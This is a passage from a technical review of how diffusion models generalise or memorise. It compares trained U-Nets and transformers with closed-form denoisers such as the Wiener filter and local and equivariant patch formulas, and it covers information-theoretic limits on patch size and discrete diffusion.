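Substituting these into the weighted average gives D* ≈ μ + Σ(y − μ)/σ². The Wiener filter reduces to the same expression at high noise, because σ² is then much larger than the eigenvalues of Σ. The best denoiser for the training set and the best linear denoiser are therefore nearly the same at high noise, so a network that matches both there could be approximating either one.

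Lower noise levels are more informative. Wang and Vastola compared the scores of three EDM models, trained by Karras and colleagues on CIFAR-10, human faces and animal faces, with those of the Wiener filter. Above σ = 1.08, the filter accounted for more than 99% of the squared size of the network's score. D* matched the network slightly better than the filter at high noise and much worse at low noise.

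The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the score is (D − y)/σ² and at high noise y is far larger than D. With pixel values between −1 and 1, a denoiser that always returned a blank grey image would also reach about 99% at σ = 10. The test inputs were pure noise centred on zero, so at low σ they were almost blank images rather than noisy photographs.

Comparing sampling paths avoids both problems. The Wiener filter's path stayed close to the network's until σ ≈ 1.92 on CIFAR-10 and σ ≈ 4.37 on the two face datasets. The path of D* diverged from the network's earlier, below σ ≈ 15, and ended much further away. The final Gaussian samples had the same colours, background, layout and shading as the network's samples, but not the same edges and textures.

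Wang and Vastola also used the closed-form solution to skip the start of sampling, jumping straight to a lower noise level before switching to the network. On CIFAR-10, a jump to σ = 12.9 cut the number of network evaluations from 35 to 25, and FID changed from 1.958 to 1.934. On human faces, a jump to σ = 32.7 cut the number from 79 to 67 and raised FID slightly, from 2.464 to 2.561. The network's early steps are thus close enough to linear that a formula can replace them with little or no increase in FID.

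Li, Dai and Qu (2024), in *Understanding Generalizability of Diffusion Models Requires Rethinking the Hidden Gaussian Structure*, directly compared the outputs of EDM models with those of the Wiener filter on noisy photographs. The models had been trained on enough face images that they did not copy the training data. The root-mean-square difference per pixel value stayed below 0.05 for noise levels σ between 20 and 80 and between 0.002 and 0.1. At noise levels between these ranges, the networks were clearly nonlinear.

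The agreement at low noise means little, because at σ = 0.02 a denoiser that returned its noisy input unchanged would already be within about 0.02 of the clean image. The comparison is more useful in the middle range, where, as Li and colleagues note, sampling creates most of the recognisable content. Even there the Wiener filter was much closer to the network than D* was. The middle range also nearly coincides with the noise levels, from σ = 0.14 to 8.4, to which Dodson and colleagues traced all the copying in their model. This is expected, since a denoiser that is close to linear cannot pick out single images.

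Li and colleagues also trained linear models to imitate the networks at ten noise levels, and the resulting models were almost identical to the Wiener filter. They interpret this as an inductive bias towards the Gaussian structure of the data. But part of the match is automatic. The Wiener filter is the best linear predictor of the clean image x from the noisy image y, so it is also the best linear predictor of the average of x given y, which is what an optimal denoiser returns. A linear model that imitates any nearly optimal denoiser must therefore end up close to the Wiener filter, even if the denoiser is far from linear.

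Their comparison across training sets is better evidence of a bias. They measured linearity by comparing the denoiser's output for a weighted sum of two noisy images with the same weighted sum of its separate outputs. Networks became more linear as the training set grew and copying stopped. The Wiener filter was a much worse approximation of networks trained on 68 or 1,094 faces, which copied, than of networks trained on 35,000 or 70,000. Li and colleagues found the closest match in networks that were small relative to their training set.

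At low noise, a combination of linear denoisers describes the networks better than a single one. Wang and Vastola grouped the training images into clusters, gave each cluster its own mean and covariance, and computed the exact denoiser for the resulting mixture of Gaussians. With one cluster this is the Wiener filter, and with one cluster per image it is D*. At low noise, the fit to the CIFAR-10 network improved up to about 100 clusters and then got worse, so the network had learned a coarser description of the data than the 50,000 individual photographs.

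### Linear denoisers fitted to different training sets

The Wiener filter is computed from a mean and a covariance, which in practice are estimated from a finite training set, so two training sets give slightly different filters. Wang and colleagues calculated the difference using random matrix theory, which describes how large matrices estimated from random data behave. Their results become exact as the number of pixel values and the number of images N grow together.

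On average over training sets, the fitted filter behaves like the filter for the true covariance, but with the noise variance σ² replaced by a larger value κ that solves

κ = σ²/(1 − m/N),  m = Σ_k λ_k/(λ_k + κ).

Here λ_k are the eigenvalues of the true covariance, and m is roughly the number of patterns that the filter keeps. With 1,000 training images, κ is 1.11σ² when m = 100 and 2σ² when m = 500. The filter treats low-variance patterns as noise more often than it should, and pulls the image towards the mean. The effect is strongest at low noise, where the filter keeps the most patterns.

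The filters from different training sets also vary around this average. Suppose they all receive the same noisy image y. The variance of their outputs along pattern k is approximately

[κ²/(N − m₂)] · [λ_k/(λ_k + κ)²] · Σ_j λ_j a_j²/(λ_j + κ)²,

where a_j is the coordinate of y − μ along u_j and m₂ is the sum of (λ_j/(λ_j + κ))². For large N the variance falls as 1/N. This is why the theory predicts agreement between data splits: two halves of a large dataset have almost the same mean and covariance.

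The factor λ_k/(λ_k + κ)² is largest when λ_k = κ, so the filters differ most on patterns whose variance matches the effective noise. At high noise these patterns describe the broad shape of the face, and at low noise they describe fine details. In the final samples, differences in the high-variance patterns start to shrink at small N, while differences in fine detail shrink only with much larger training sets.

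Wang and colleagues tested the predictions on their U-Nets and diffusion transformers. Networks trained on 3,000 faces no longer copied training images, but their samples had smooth textures and looked like the average face. The theory predicts this pull towards the mean, which disappeared at about 30,000 images. The theory also predicts which starting noise leads to the largest disagreement between networks trained on separate halves of the data. For U-Nets trained on 30,000 faces at 64×64 pixels, the rank correlation between predicted and measured disagreement was 0.33 over 1,000 starting points.

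A correlation of 0.33 is modest, but the prediction uses only the data covariance and the size of the training set. The deep networks also differed by much more than the linear theory predicts. Still, linear denoisers account for agreement on colours and layout, so only agreement on textures and edges would suggest a bias specific to deep networks.

### When storing images lowers the training loss

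A linear denoiser is the one-component case of the exact denoiser for a mixture of Gaussians. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, by Buchanan, Pai, Ma and De Bortoli, uses these mixture denoisers to study what happens as capacity grows. The N training points come from K well-separated Gaussian clusters in n dimensions, each with variance v. The denoiser has M components with adjustable centres and one adjustable variance. It can represent the best denoiser for the true distribution when M = K, and it can equal D* when M = N by putting a centre on every training point and setting the variance to zero.

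For values of M in between, they compare the training losses of two fixed denoisers. The generalising denoiser uses the true clusters. The other stores M of the training points and applies the formula for D* to those alone, so all its samples are copies of them.

On the training set, the loss of the generalising denoiser exceeds that of D* by about

n·vσ²/(v + σ²).

This is the loss of a Wiener filter inside a single cluster. The storing denoiser has almost no excess loss on the M points it has stored. On each of the others it returns a stored point from the same cluster, or an average of several, and its squared error is between nv and 2nv. Its average excess is therefore C(1 − M/N)·nv, with C between 1 and 2. As M grows this falls in a straight line to zero, while the loss of the generalising denoiser stays where it is. The two are equal at

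M⋆ = N·[1 − (1/C)·A],

where A is the average of σ²/(v + σ²) over noise levels, weighted as in the training loss.

The hypothesis is that a trained model copies the training data when M is above M⋆ and generalises when M is below it. A model with more than K components can always represent the generalising denoiser, so the model class does not force it to copy. Above M⋆, storing the training points gives a lower loss than generalising.

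To test this, Buchanan and colleagues trained models by gradient descent for many combinations of N, K and n, and recorded the smallest M at which at least half of the samples were copies by the one-third rule. They then fitted a single weighting of noise levels so that M⋆ would match these values. The best weighting gave M⋆ = (4/5)N, which predicted the recorded values to within one or two components on average, including for combinations left out of the fit. A second set of models, for coloured clothing images whose clusters vary only in colour, showed the same abrupt change to copying.

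The weak point is the weighting, which the researchers chose to fit the results instead of using the one from training. The hypothesis requires only that some weighting works. The evidence for it is that a single weighting fits every combination and that the threshold is proportional to N, as the formula requires.

The result does not carry over directly to the capacity of real networks. In a mixture model, the number of parameters needed for copying grows in proportion to N, because the model uses a fixed number of parameters for each image it stores. U-Nets have no such fixed number per image, and in those that Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained on generated images, the number of parameters needed grew as N².

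## Exact solutions for local and translation-equivariant denoisers

The Wiener filter reproduces the colours and layout of a trained network's samples but not their edges and textures. A convolutional network can produce them because its output can be nonlinear in the noisy image. Its architecture still restricts it to be local and translation equivariant. Translation equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Kamb and Ganguli found the denoiser with the lowest training loss under each restriction and under both together. All three denoisers have formulas much like that of the empirical optimal denoiser D*, and sampling with them requires no neural network.

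The derivations use the fact that, at any noise level σ, the squared-error loss of a denoiser D exceeds that of D* by the average of ‖D(y, σ) − D*(y, σ)‖² over noisy training images. The best denoiser in a restricted class is therefore the one closest to D* in mean squared distance over these images.

### Equivariance alone

Let T shift an image by some number of pixels, with pixels that leave at one edge re-entering at the opposite edge. A 32×32 image has 1,024 such shifts, counting the shift by zero. An equivariant denoiser satisfies D(Ty, σ) = T D(y, σ), so its output for y fixes its output for every shifted version of y. The best output for y minimises the total error over all of them:

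Σ_T p(Ty; σ) ‖T D(y, σ) − D*(Ty, σ)‖².

Shifting two images together does not change the distance between them, so each term equals p(Ty; σ) ‖D(y, σ) − T⁻¹D*(Ty, σ)‖², where T⁻¹ undoes the shift. The minimiser is the average of the images T⁻¹D*(Ty, σ), weighted by p(Ty; σ). Substituting the formulas for D* and p gives

D(y, σ) = Σᵢ Σ_T wᵢ,T T xᵢ,  with  wᵢ,T ∝ exp(−‖y − T xᵢ‖²/2σ²),

where the weights sum to one. This is D* for a larger training set that contains every shift of every training image, so its samples are shifted training images and nothing else. A test for copying based on pixel distance could still count many of them as new.

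The proof requires only that the transformations preserve distances. It therefore also covers rotations, which some diffusion models for molecules build into their architecture.

### Locality alone

Let R_q(y) be the patch of y around pixel q, and suppose that the output at q may depend on y only through this patch. The squared error is a sum over pixels, so each pixel poses a separate problem: predict the clean value x_q from the noisy patch. The best prediction is the average clean value given the patch,

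D_q(y, σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ,q xᵢ,q,  with  wᵢ,q ∝ exp(−‖R_q(y) − R_q(xᵢ)‖²/2σ²).

The only change from D* is that each pixel has its own set of weights. In D*, all pixels share one set, so they all move towards the same training image. With separate weights, the top left corner of a sample can move towards one training image while the bottom right corner moves towards another. Pixels whose patches do not overlap cannot influence each other within a single sampling step, but influence can spread through overlapping patches over many steps.

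The patches still have to come from the same position in the training images. On centred faces, for example, the estimate for a pixel near the left eye uses only training patches from that position.

Locality may also explain why the networks of Kadkhodaie and colleagues did much worse on faces with scrambled pixels, where most of the information useful for denoising a pixel lies outside the small patch around it.

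### Both restrictions together

A denoiser that is both local and equivariant applies one function to the patch around every pixel. Training then pools the patches from all positions into a single regression problem, and the solution is

D_q(y, σ) = Σ_z w_z,q z_c,  with  w_z,q ∝ exp(−‖R_q(y) − z‖²/2σ²),

where z runs over every patch at every position in every training image, and z_c is the centre pixel of z. Each pixel of a sample can now move towards a patch from anywhere in the training set. The table compares the four cases for 50,000 training images of 32×32 pixels, with patches that wrap around the edges.

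| Restriction | What the formula compares with the noisy input | Number of candidates | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Whole training images | 50,000 | Training images |
| Equivariance | Whole training images in every shift | 51.2 million | Shifted training images |
| Locality | Training patches at the same position | 50,000 per pixel | Mosaics of patches in their original positions |
| Both | Training patches at any position | 51.2 million per pixel | Mosaics of patches from any position |

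Kamb and Ganguli call the last three the equivariant, local and equivariant local score machines. Locality makes mosaics possible, while equivariance alone adds almost nothing new.

### Where the sampling paths end

As the noise level falls to zero, the weights at each pixel concentrate on the training patch nearest to the patch around that pixel. Kamb and Ganguli prove that, as a result, every pixel of the final image equals the centre pixel of its nearest training patch, provided the sampling path and its speed both converge. They call such an image locally consistent.

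This follows from the sampling equation dy/dσ = (y − D)/σ. If the gap between y and D at some pixel approached a nonzero value, the speed there would grow without limit as σ approached zero. The gap must therefore shrink to zero, and D at that pixel approaches the centre pixel of the nearest training patch.

The rule fixes only the centre pixel. The rest of the patch has to be closer to that training patch than to any other, so neighbouring pixels can take their values from different training images. If the patch shrinks as the noise falls, the theorem constrains only patches of the final size. Patches of 3×3 pixels constrain the sample weakly, so most of its larger structure must come from the bigger patches used at earlier, noisier steps.

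The theorem does not give the probability of each ending, and there is no density to compute it from. The score of a density is a gradient, so the sensitivity of output pixel q to input pixel r must equal that of output pixel r to input pixel q. In a local denoiser, the first depends on the patch around q and the second on the patch around r, and the two generally differ. The local denoiser therefore does not give the score of any noisy distribution, and neither do the polynomial denoisers of Levine and Weiss.

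### One black image and one white image

The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, with 3×3 patches that wrap around the edges. Write black as −1 and white as +1. Every training patch is then all −1 or all +1 wherever it comes from, so adding equivariance to locality changes nothing. Let S_q be the sum of the nine noisy values around pixel q. The squared distances from the noisy patch to the two training patches differ by 4S_q, and the algebra for the two data points −1 and +1 gives

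D_q(y, σ) = tanh(S_q/σ²).

The unrestricted denoiser D* has the same form but uses the sum over the whole image instead of S_q. That sum is the same for every pixel, so every pixel moves towards the same colour.

The two denoisers also start pushing images towards black or white at different noise levels. Suppose that every pixel of a noisy 32×32 image is brighter than mid-grey by the same small amount m. The estimate of D* is then about 1,024m/σ², which exceeds m and pushes the image towards white once σ falls below 32. The local estimate is about 9m/σ², which exceeds m only when σ is below 3. Between those levels, D* pushes the whole image towards one colour, while the local denoiser still pulls every pixel towards grey. Below σ = 3, the local denoiser pushes each neighbourhood towards black or white separately.

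The finished samples contain only black and white pixels, and every pixel has the majority colour of the 3×3 block around it, so it matches at least four of its eight neighbours. A line one pixel wide breaks this rule because each of its pixels matches only two neighbours, and a white square on a black background breaks it because a corner pixel matches at most three. A 4×4 square without its four corner pixels satisfies the rule, as do vertical stripes two pixels wide. Dividing a 32×32 image into 16 such stripes and colouring each one black or white gives 65,536 permitted images, two of which are in the training set.

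If the true distribution contained only plain black and plain white images, the other 65,534 would all be errors. Locality alone can therefore produce new images, but it does not ensure that they fit the true distribution. Restricting the denoiser to a patch does no harm only when the pixels outside the patch would add no information about the clean value at the centre. Otherwise it causes mistakes, such as the wrong number of trouser legs in a picture of clothing.

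The rule holds exactly only when the sampler takes small enough steps. Kamb and Ganguli found that a few pixels violated it when the steps were large, and they expect trained networks to follow it only approximately.

### Position information from the image border

Most convolutional networks pad each image with zeros instead of wrapping it around, so a patch that extends past the border contains a block of exact zeros. Noise almost never produces an exact zero, so the block shows which border is near the pixel at the patch's centre and how far away it is.

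The only change to Kamb and Ganguli's formula is that the sum over z is now restricted to training patches with zeros in the same places. For an interior pixel, the sum includes patches from anywhere in the interior, and for a pixel near the left edge, it includes patches at the same distance from that edge. A patch that overlaps two edges at a corner determines the pixel's position exactly, so the sum includes only patches from that position.

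How much the image border reveals about a pixel's position depends on the patch size. In a 32×32 image with 3×3 patches, 900 of the 1,024 pixels have patches that do not touch the border, and these pixels all share one pool of training patches. With 17×17 patches, only the pixels in the central 16×16 block share a pool. Once the patches are large enough to reach a vertical and a horizontal border from every pixel, every position is known and the equivariant local denoiser becomes the plain local one. A convolutional network can therefore treat eyes and chins differently even though it applies the same filters everywhere. Kamb and Ganguli also trained networks with wrap-around padding, which removes this information about position.

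### What the formulas assume

Each formula gives the function with the lowest loss among all functions that have the stated patches and symmetry. Applying it to a trained network assumes that the network can represent this function and that training finds it, and neither is obvious. The formula treats each noise level as a separate problem, while a network uses the same parameters for all of them. On CIFAR-10, the equivariant local formula also compares each noisy patch with tens of millions of training patches. A network of ordinary size does not store all of these patches, so it can only approximate the result.

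The case for these assumptions is mainly empirical. Kamb and Ganguli report that the formulas closely predict individual images generated by trained convolutional networks, once the patch size is matched to each network. They measured the patch size and found that it shrinks as the noise falls, but they could not predict it from the data.

### How much information a patch may carry

A later theory addresses the choice of patch size. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, consider denoisers in which the estimate for pixel q depends on the noisy image only through some observation C_q. The observation can be a patch, but it can also be any other projection of the image or even a randomised measurement. The best estimate is

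D_q = Σᵢ P(xᵢ | C_q) xᵢ,q,

where P(xᵢ | C_q) is the probability that the observation came from training image xᵢ. They name these denoisers BIRD models, for Bayesian information-restricted diffusion. The local denoiser is one example, and the equivariant ones fit into the framework after a small extension.

A BIRD model behaves like D* at pixel q when one training image holds nearly all the probability. To see when this happens, take an observation C that came from training image x₁. Its weight is proportional to P(C | x₁), the probability of observing C when the clean image is x₁. The other images have a combined weight of about N·P(C), where P(C) is the average of that probability over the true distribution. The logarithm of the ratio is

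ln[P(C | x₁)/P(C)] − ln N.

The average of the first term is the mutual information I between the clean image and the observation, which measures how much the observation reveals about the image. The weight on x₁ is usually larger than all the other images' weights combined if I is greater than ln N, but smaller if I is less than ln N.

Hunt and colleagues make this argument exact in the limit of large training sets and high-dimensional observations, for distributions whose tails are not too heavy. The entropy of the weights, which measures how widely they spread over the training images, is ln N − I when ln N exceeds I, and zero otherwise. The boundary between the two phases is therefore

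ln N = I.

More noise or a smaller patch lowers I, and more data raises ln N, so all three move a model towards generalisation. Adding data has the weakest effect because it depends only on the logarithm of N. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, ln N is 10.8, and a thousand times as many images would add only 6.9.

A small patch requires far less data than a whole image because the information in a patch grows with its number of pixels. If greyscale pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.5, one noisy pixel carries at most ½ ln(1 + 0.25/σ²) nats about the clean image, and a patch carries at most the sum over its pixels. At σ = 1 the limit is 9.0 nats for a 9×9 patch, so about e^9.0 ≈ 8,400 training images are certain to be enough. For a full 32×32 image the limit is 114 nats, which corresponds to about e^114 ≈ 10⁵⁰ images.

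The table turns the calculation around. It shows the largest square patch that is certain to stay on the generalising side with 50,000 images.

| Noise level σ | Most information per pixel | Pixels allowed | Side of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0012 | 8,667 | 93 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 790 | 28 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 97 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 16 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 6.6 | 2.6 |

These limits treat the pixels as independent. Neighbouring pixels in photographs share much of their information, so real patches can be larger before they reach the boundary. The critical patch size still shrinks as the noise falls, and Hunt and colleagues prove that for a broad class of images it is proportional to σ√(ln N) at high noise. This gives a reason for the shrinking patches in trained networks, one that Kamb and Ganguli had already suggested in outline. A patch of fixed size would enter the copying phase at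 some point during sampling, which a shrinking patch can avoid.

To test the boundary, Hunt and colleagues computed the entropy of the weights for 5×5 patches over a range of noise levels and training set sizes. The measured curves closely followed the formula on two kinds of artificial data for which they could calculate the mutual information. The test on CIFAR-10 and CelebA is weaker because nobody can compute the exact mutual information for photographs. For these datasets, they compared the measurements with an upper limit based on the covariance of the data.

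In this theory, "memorise" means that the weights at one pixel have collapsed onto one training image, which is a narrower meaning than in studies of generated samples. In a local model, distant pixels can collapse onto different images, so the sample is a new mosaic of copied pieces. Most tests for copying would not flag such a sample, but a model built from a different training set would produce a different mosaic from the same noise. When the model generalises, the formula gives nearly the same result for any large training set, as the networks trained on separate halves of a dataset did. That common result is the best local denoiser for the true distribution, though it can still be a poor denoiser if the patch leaves out too much.

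### The smallest useful patch

Very small patches avoid collapse but denoise badly. Hunt and colleagues denoised one test image and one training image at σ = 1 using three patch sizes. A 7×7 patch gave the best result on the test image. A 5×5 patch did poorly on both images, and a 15×15 patch restored the training image perfectly but failed on the test image. They argue that in high dimensions the best patch size is generally the critical one, because it uses as much information as possible without collapsing onto single images.

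A useful patch also has to cover the correlations that help with denoising. In photographs, the power at spatial frequency k (the strength of patterns that repeat k times per unit of length) falls roughly as A/k^(2−δ), where δ is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Coarse patterns are therefore much stronger than fine ones. The Wiener filter halves a pattern at the frequency where this power has fallen to σ². The inverse of that frequency is

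L_spec = (σ²/A)^(1/(2−δ)).

Hunt and colleagues call this length the spectral scale. It is roughly the radius over which the Wiener filter averages pixels, so a patch much smaller than L_spec leaves out pixels that even a linear denoiser would use.

The model works well only if the critical patch size is at least about as large as the spectral scale. When δ = 0, the spectral scale is proportional to σ, and so is the critical size. If the training set is large enough at one noise level, it is then large enough at all of them, and larger images require no more data. When δ is positive, the spectral scale grows slightly faster than σ. Setting the two lengths equal at the highest noise level that matters, where the spectral scale reaches the width of the image, gives

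ln N ∝ (image width)^δ.

This is much better than the unrestricted denoiser, for which ln N grows with the number of pixels, but the small exponent still matters. If 50,000 images are just enough at a width of 32 pixels, the same rule would require about 4 million images at a width of 1,024 pixels for δ = 0.1, 2.5 billion for δ = 0.2 and 20 trillion for δ = 0.3. These figures are only illustrative because the formula omits constant factors, but they show how strongly the result depends on how close photographs are to δ = 0. Hunt and colleagues found that the critical and spectral scales were generally close and changed similarly with noise on greyscale versions of CelebA and CIFAR-10 and on MNIST's handwritten digits.

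Restricting the information a denoiser can use, for example to a patch of a given size, cannot account for every bias of a trained network. Hunt and colleagues note that BIRD models cannot express a preference for linear functions, but Li and colleagues found that networks become more linear as their training sets grow.

### Discrete diffusion

The same approach works for discrete data. In discrete diffusion, each position holds one of K possible tokens, and the noise replaces tokens instead of adding numbers to them. In *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026) derive the best local and equivariant denoiser for two kinds of replacement.

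In uniform diffusion, a token keeps its value with probability α and otherwise takes a random value from the K possibilities. A noisy token matches the clean one with probability α + (1 − α)/K, and it takes any particular other value with probability (1 − α)/K. Every mismatch between a noisy patch and a training patch therefore divides the weight of that training patch by

e^β = 1 + αK/(1 − α).

A training patch with d mismatches has a weight proportional to e^(−βd). The probability of a clean value is the weighted share of training patches with that value at their centre. The number of mismatches, or Hamming distance, replaces squared distance. For K = 2, each mismatch divides the weight by 3 at α = 0.5 and by 19 at α = 0.9. As the noise vanishes, only the nearest training patches count.

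Without locality, this denoiser copies its training set, just as D* does. The usual sampler draws each token separately, so two tokens could follow different training images. But with small enough steps, two tokens rarely change in the same step, and the probability of producing anything but a training image provably approaches zero. Bechara and colleagues used the formula to generate 600 images, with 5,000 greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs as the training set. Even with 40 steps, each image matched its nearest training image in more than 98.8% of its tokens.

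They then trained convolutional networks with fixed patch sizes on 5,000 images and compared their predictions for held-out images with the local formula. With 3×3 patches, the network and the formula chose the same most likely value 99.6% of the time on black-and-white MNIST digits and 92.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 photographs with eight grey levels. Agreement on CIFAR-10 fell to 89.1% with 5×5 patches and 82.5% with 7×7 patches, probably because the training set covers a smaller share of the possible larger patches. With eight grey levels there are 134 million possible 3×3 patches and about 10⁴⁴ possible 7×7 patches, but the training set contains only about 5 million patches. Where training patches are sparse, the formula depends heavily on a few of them, and the assumption that the network reaches the optimum begins to fail. Training on more images narrowed the gap between the network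 and the formula.

Masked diffusion, the second kind, replaces tokens with a blank marker. The tokens that remain visible are correct, so a single mismatch rules out a training patch. The best denoiser finds the training patches that agree with every visible token and returns the proportion of each token value at their centres. This is the uniform formula with β set to infinity. If no training patch agrees, the formula is undefined.

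Trained masked models do give sensible answers in such cases, but the corruption process, its reversal and the two architectural restrictions don't explain why. In uniform diffusion, the noise level determines β and therefore how much weight an imperfect match receives, whereas in masked diffusion the formula gives it zero weight. Bechara and colleagues propose that the explanation lies in the network's output layer, which converts finite numbers into probabilities and so can never return exactly zero. They therefore kept the uniform formula but fitted β to each trained network.

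The fitted version matched the networks much better than the exact lookup in most cases. For photographs with eight grey levels and 5×5 patches, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between network and formula was 4.20 for the exact lookup and 0.11 for the fitted version. The comparison included only cases where some training patch matched exactly, so the exact lookup always gave an answer. The exact lookup was marginally closer only for MNIST digits with 3×3 patches, where the training patches cover most of the patches that can occur.

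The fitted values of β for the photographs with eight grey levels fell from 4.4 for 3×3 patches to 1.6 for 7×7 patches, so the networks tolerated more mismatches as exact matches became rarer. Bechara and colleagues present this version as a heuristic and report that it does not fit every case. Finite outputs explain why a network never gives a value zero probability, but the greater weight on training patches with fewer mismatches must come from the architecture or from training.

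## Testing the exact solutions against trained networks

Each formula for a restricted denoiser predicts the individual pictures that a trained network should generate. If the formula describes the network well, both should turn the same noise into the same picture, even though the formula uses none of the network's weights.

Kamb and Ganguli ran this test on two small convolutional networks. One was a ResNet, a stack of 3×3 convolutions with shortcuts around the layers. Each of its output pixels can depend on at most a 17×17 patch of the input. The other was a U-Net, whose patches can cover the whole 32×32 image. They left out attention and normalisation layers because both can carry information across the whole image. They trained the networks on MNIST digits, FashionMNIST clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and CelebA faces.

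For each pair of pictures, they computed r², the share of the variation in one picture's pixel values that the other accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for unrelated pictures. They took the median over 100 starting noise images. As a baseline, they repeated this with the empirical optimal denoiser D*, which turns every noise image into a training image.

### Setting the patch size

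Kamb and Ganguli used the trained network to choose the patch size at each noise level. They ran the network's sampler on a separate set of noise images and, at every step, compared its estimate of the noise with estimates from formulas that used square patches of different sizes. They recorded the best-matching size for each image and used the median across images.

For both networks, the fitted patches start large and shrink to 3×3 for the last few steps. Below σ ≈ 0.5 they are less than about 5 pixels wide. Early in sampling, the U-Net's patches are larger than the ResNet's, probably because the ResNet's receptive field is only 17×17 pixels.

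The table gives the median r² between each network and the formulas. Sampling took 20 steps for the formulas and 150 for the networks. "Wrapped" marks networks with wrap-around padding.

| Training images | Network | Equivariant local formula | Local formula | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | U-Net | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| MNIST | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| MNIST | ResNet, wrapped | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
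| FashionMNIST | U-Net | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| FashionMNIST | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, wrapped | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| CelebA | U-Net | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | U-Net with attention | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The better of the two local formulas beat D* on at least 92% of the noise images in every row. Pictures of clothing on a black background resemble one another, so even a copy of the wrong garment scores 0.80. The CIFAR-10 and CelebA rows are more informative because their baselines are much lower.

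The formula also makes the same mistakes as the networks. Starting from the same noise, both produced trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. A formula that matched only the overall brightness of a picture would be unlikely to reproduce these errors.

Small differences in the table mean little, because the number of sampling steps alone can change the values by up to 0.1. When Kamb and Ganguli sampled the networks with 20 steps instead of 150, r² for the CIFAR-10 U-Net fell from 0.90 to 0.82. They have no explanation for why a formula run with 20 steps matches a network run with 150 steps better than a network run with 20.

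### A network with attention

The hardest case for the theory, in the last row of the table, is a publicly available U-Net whose attention layers violate the assumption of locality. The formula scored 0.77, compared with 0.48 for D*. With 20 steps, the scores were 0.75 and 0.47.

Kamb and Ganguli sorted the pairs of pictures into three rough groups. In some, the network produced an incoherent image that closely matched the formula's. In others, it produced a recognisable object that looked little like the formula's picture. In the largest group, which fell between these two, the network's picture looked like a cleaned-up version of the formula's mosaic, often with a foreground object separated from a smoothed background. Locality therefore explains much of the layout of these samples but not their coherence.

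### How much the fitting helps

The fitted patch sizes give the theory little freedom to match individual pictures, because they consist of one whole number for each of 20 sampling steps, and the same 20 numbers apply to every noise image. For the network with attention, Kamb and Ganguli reused the patch sizes they had fitted to the ResNet, so they fitted nothing to that network.

Depending on the patch size, the local formula can be anything from D* to a denoiser that looks at one pixel at a time. Kamb and Ganguli take the patch size from the network, so they show that the network behaves like the best denoiser with that patch size, but not why it uses that size or that convolution is responsible for it.

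Other studies share this limitation. According to *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), which puts several patch denoisers into one framework, the local formula's patch sizes come from a manual search.

The patch size can also be chosen using the data. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) measures how well the equivariant local formula denoises 32×32 face photographs. On test images, small patches work best at low noise and larger ones at high noise, the same trend that Kamb and Ganguli found by fitting to networks. Starting at the lowest noise level, Hunt and colleagues enlarge the patch until the error on about 2,000 validation images stops falling, and only then compare the formula with U-Nets and diffusion transformers. Their calibration doesn't use the networks, but it still assumes a square patch.

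The study of face photographs also finds that, at low noise, the formula and the network agree less on test images than on training images. This is probably because the training set covers the possible patches too thinly, as it does for the discrete denoisers of Bechara and colleagues.

### Where four networks depart from the optimal denoiser

Kamb and Ganguli built their networks to suit the theory, whereas Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025) started from standard architectures in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*. They compared D* with four CIFAR-10 models, two of them U-Nets from Karras and colleagues and two of them transformers. At each of 150 noise levels between 0.01 and 100, they measured the squared difference between each model's output and that of D* on 10,000 noisy training images.

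All four networks were close to D* at low and high noise and far from it between σ = 0.3 and 10. Dodson and colleagues found that all the copying in their model happened in roughly this range. At σ = 3, the networks' outputs differed from D* in visibly the same way, despite their different architectures and training recipes. Almost any good denoiser would be close to D* at low and high noise, so the agreement there is not evidence that the networks have learned D*.

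Niedoba and colleagues then measured locality directly. They computed how strongly each output pixel responds to each input pixel, averaged over 1,000 noisy images, and found the smallest square around the output pixel that contains half of the total response. For one of the U-Nets, this square was 3×3 pixels at σ = 0.03 and 13×13 at σ = 30. The square also grew with σ in another U-Net and in a diffusion transformer. The transformer has no convolutions, so they can't explain its locality.

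Niedoba and colleagues also explain why a network loses so little by ignoring distant pixels. At low noise, a small patch of a noisy training image is enough to identify the image it came from, so a local estimate matches D*. At high noise, both give every training image nearly equal weight. A denoiser loses much by ignoring distant pixels only at intermediate noise levels, which is also where the networks differ from D*.

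### Composites of patch estimates

From this observation they built a training-free denoiser, the patch set posterior composite. It computes the best estimate of every clean patch from the corresponding noisy patch, using training patches from the same position, and then averages the estimates wherever patches overlap. In the notation used for the local formula,

D_q(y, σ) = average over patches C containing q of Σᵢ wᵢ,C xᵢ,q,  with  wᵢ,C ∝ exp(−‖y_C − xᵢ,C‖²/2σ²),

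where y_C is the part of y inside the patch C. Kamb and Ganguli's formula uses only the patch centred on q. The composite uses every patch that covers q, so with s×s patches each pixel depends on a square 2s − 1 pixels wide.

One version of the composite uses square patches, whose sizes Niedoba and colleagues tuned for each dataset. The other bases the shape of each patch on the network's measured response, adding pixels in order of importance until the patch contains a chosen share of the total response. The second version uses more information from the trained network, so its better match to the network is partly a result of the fitting.

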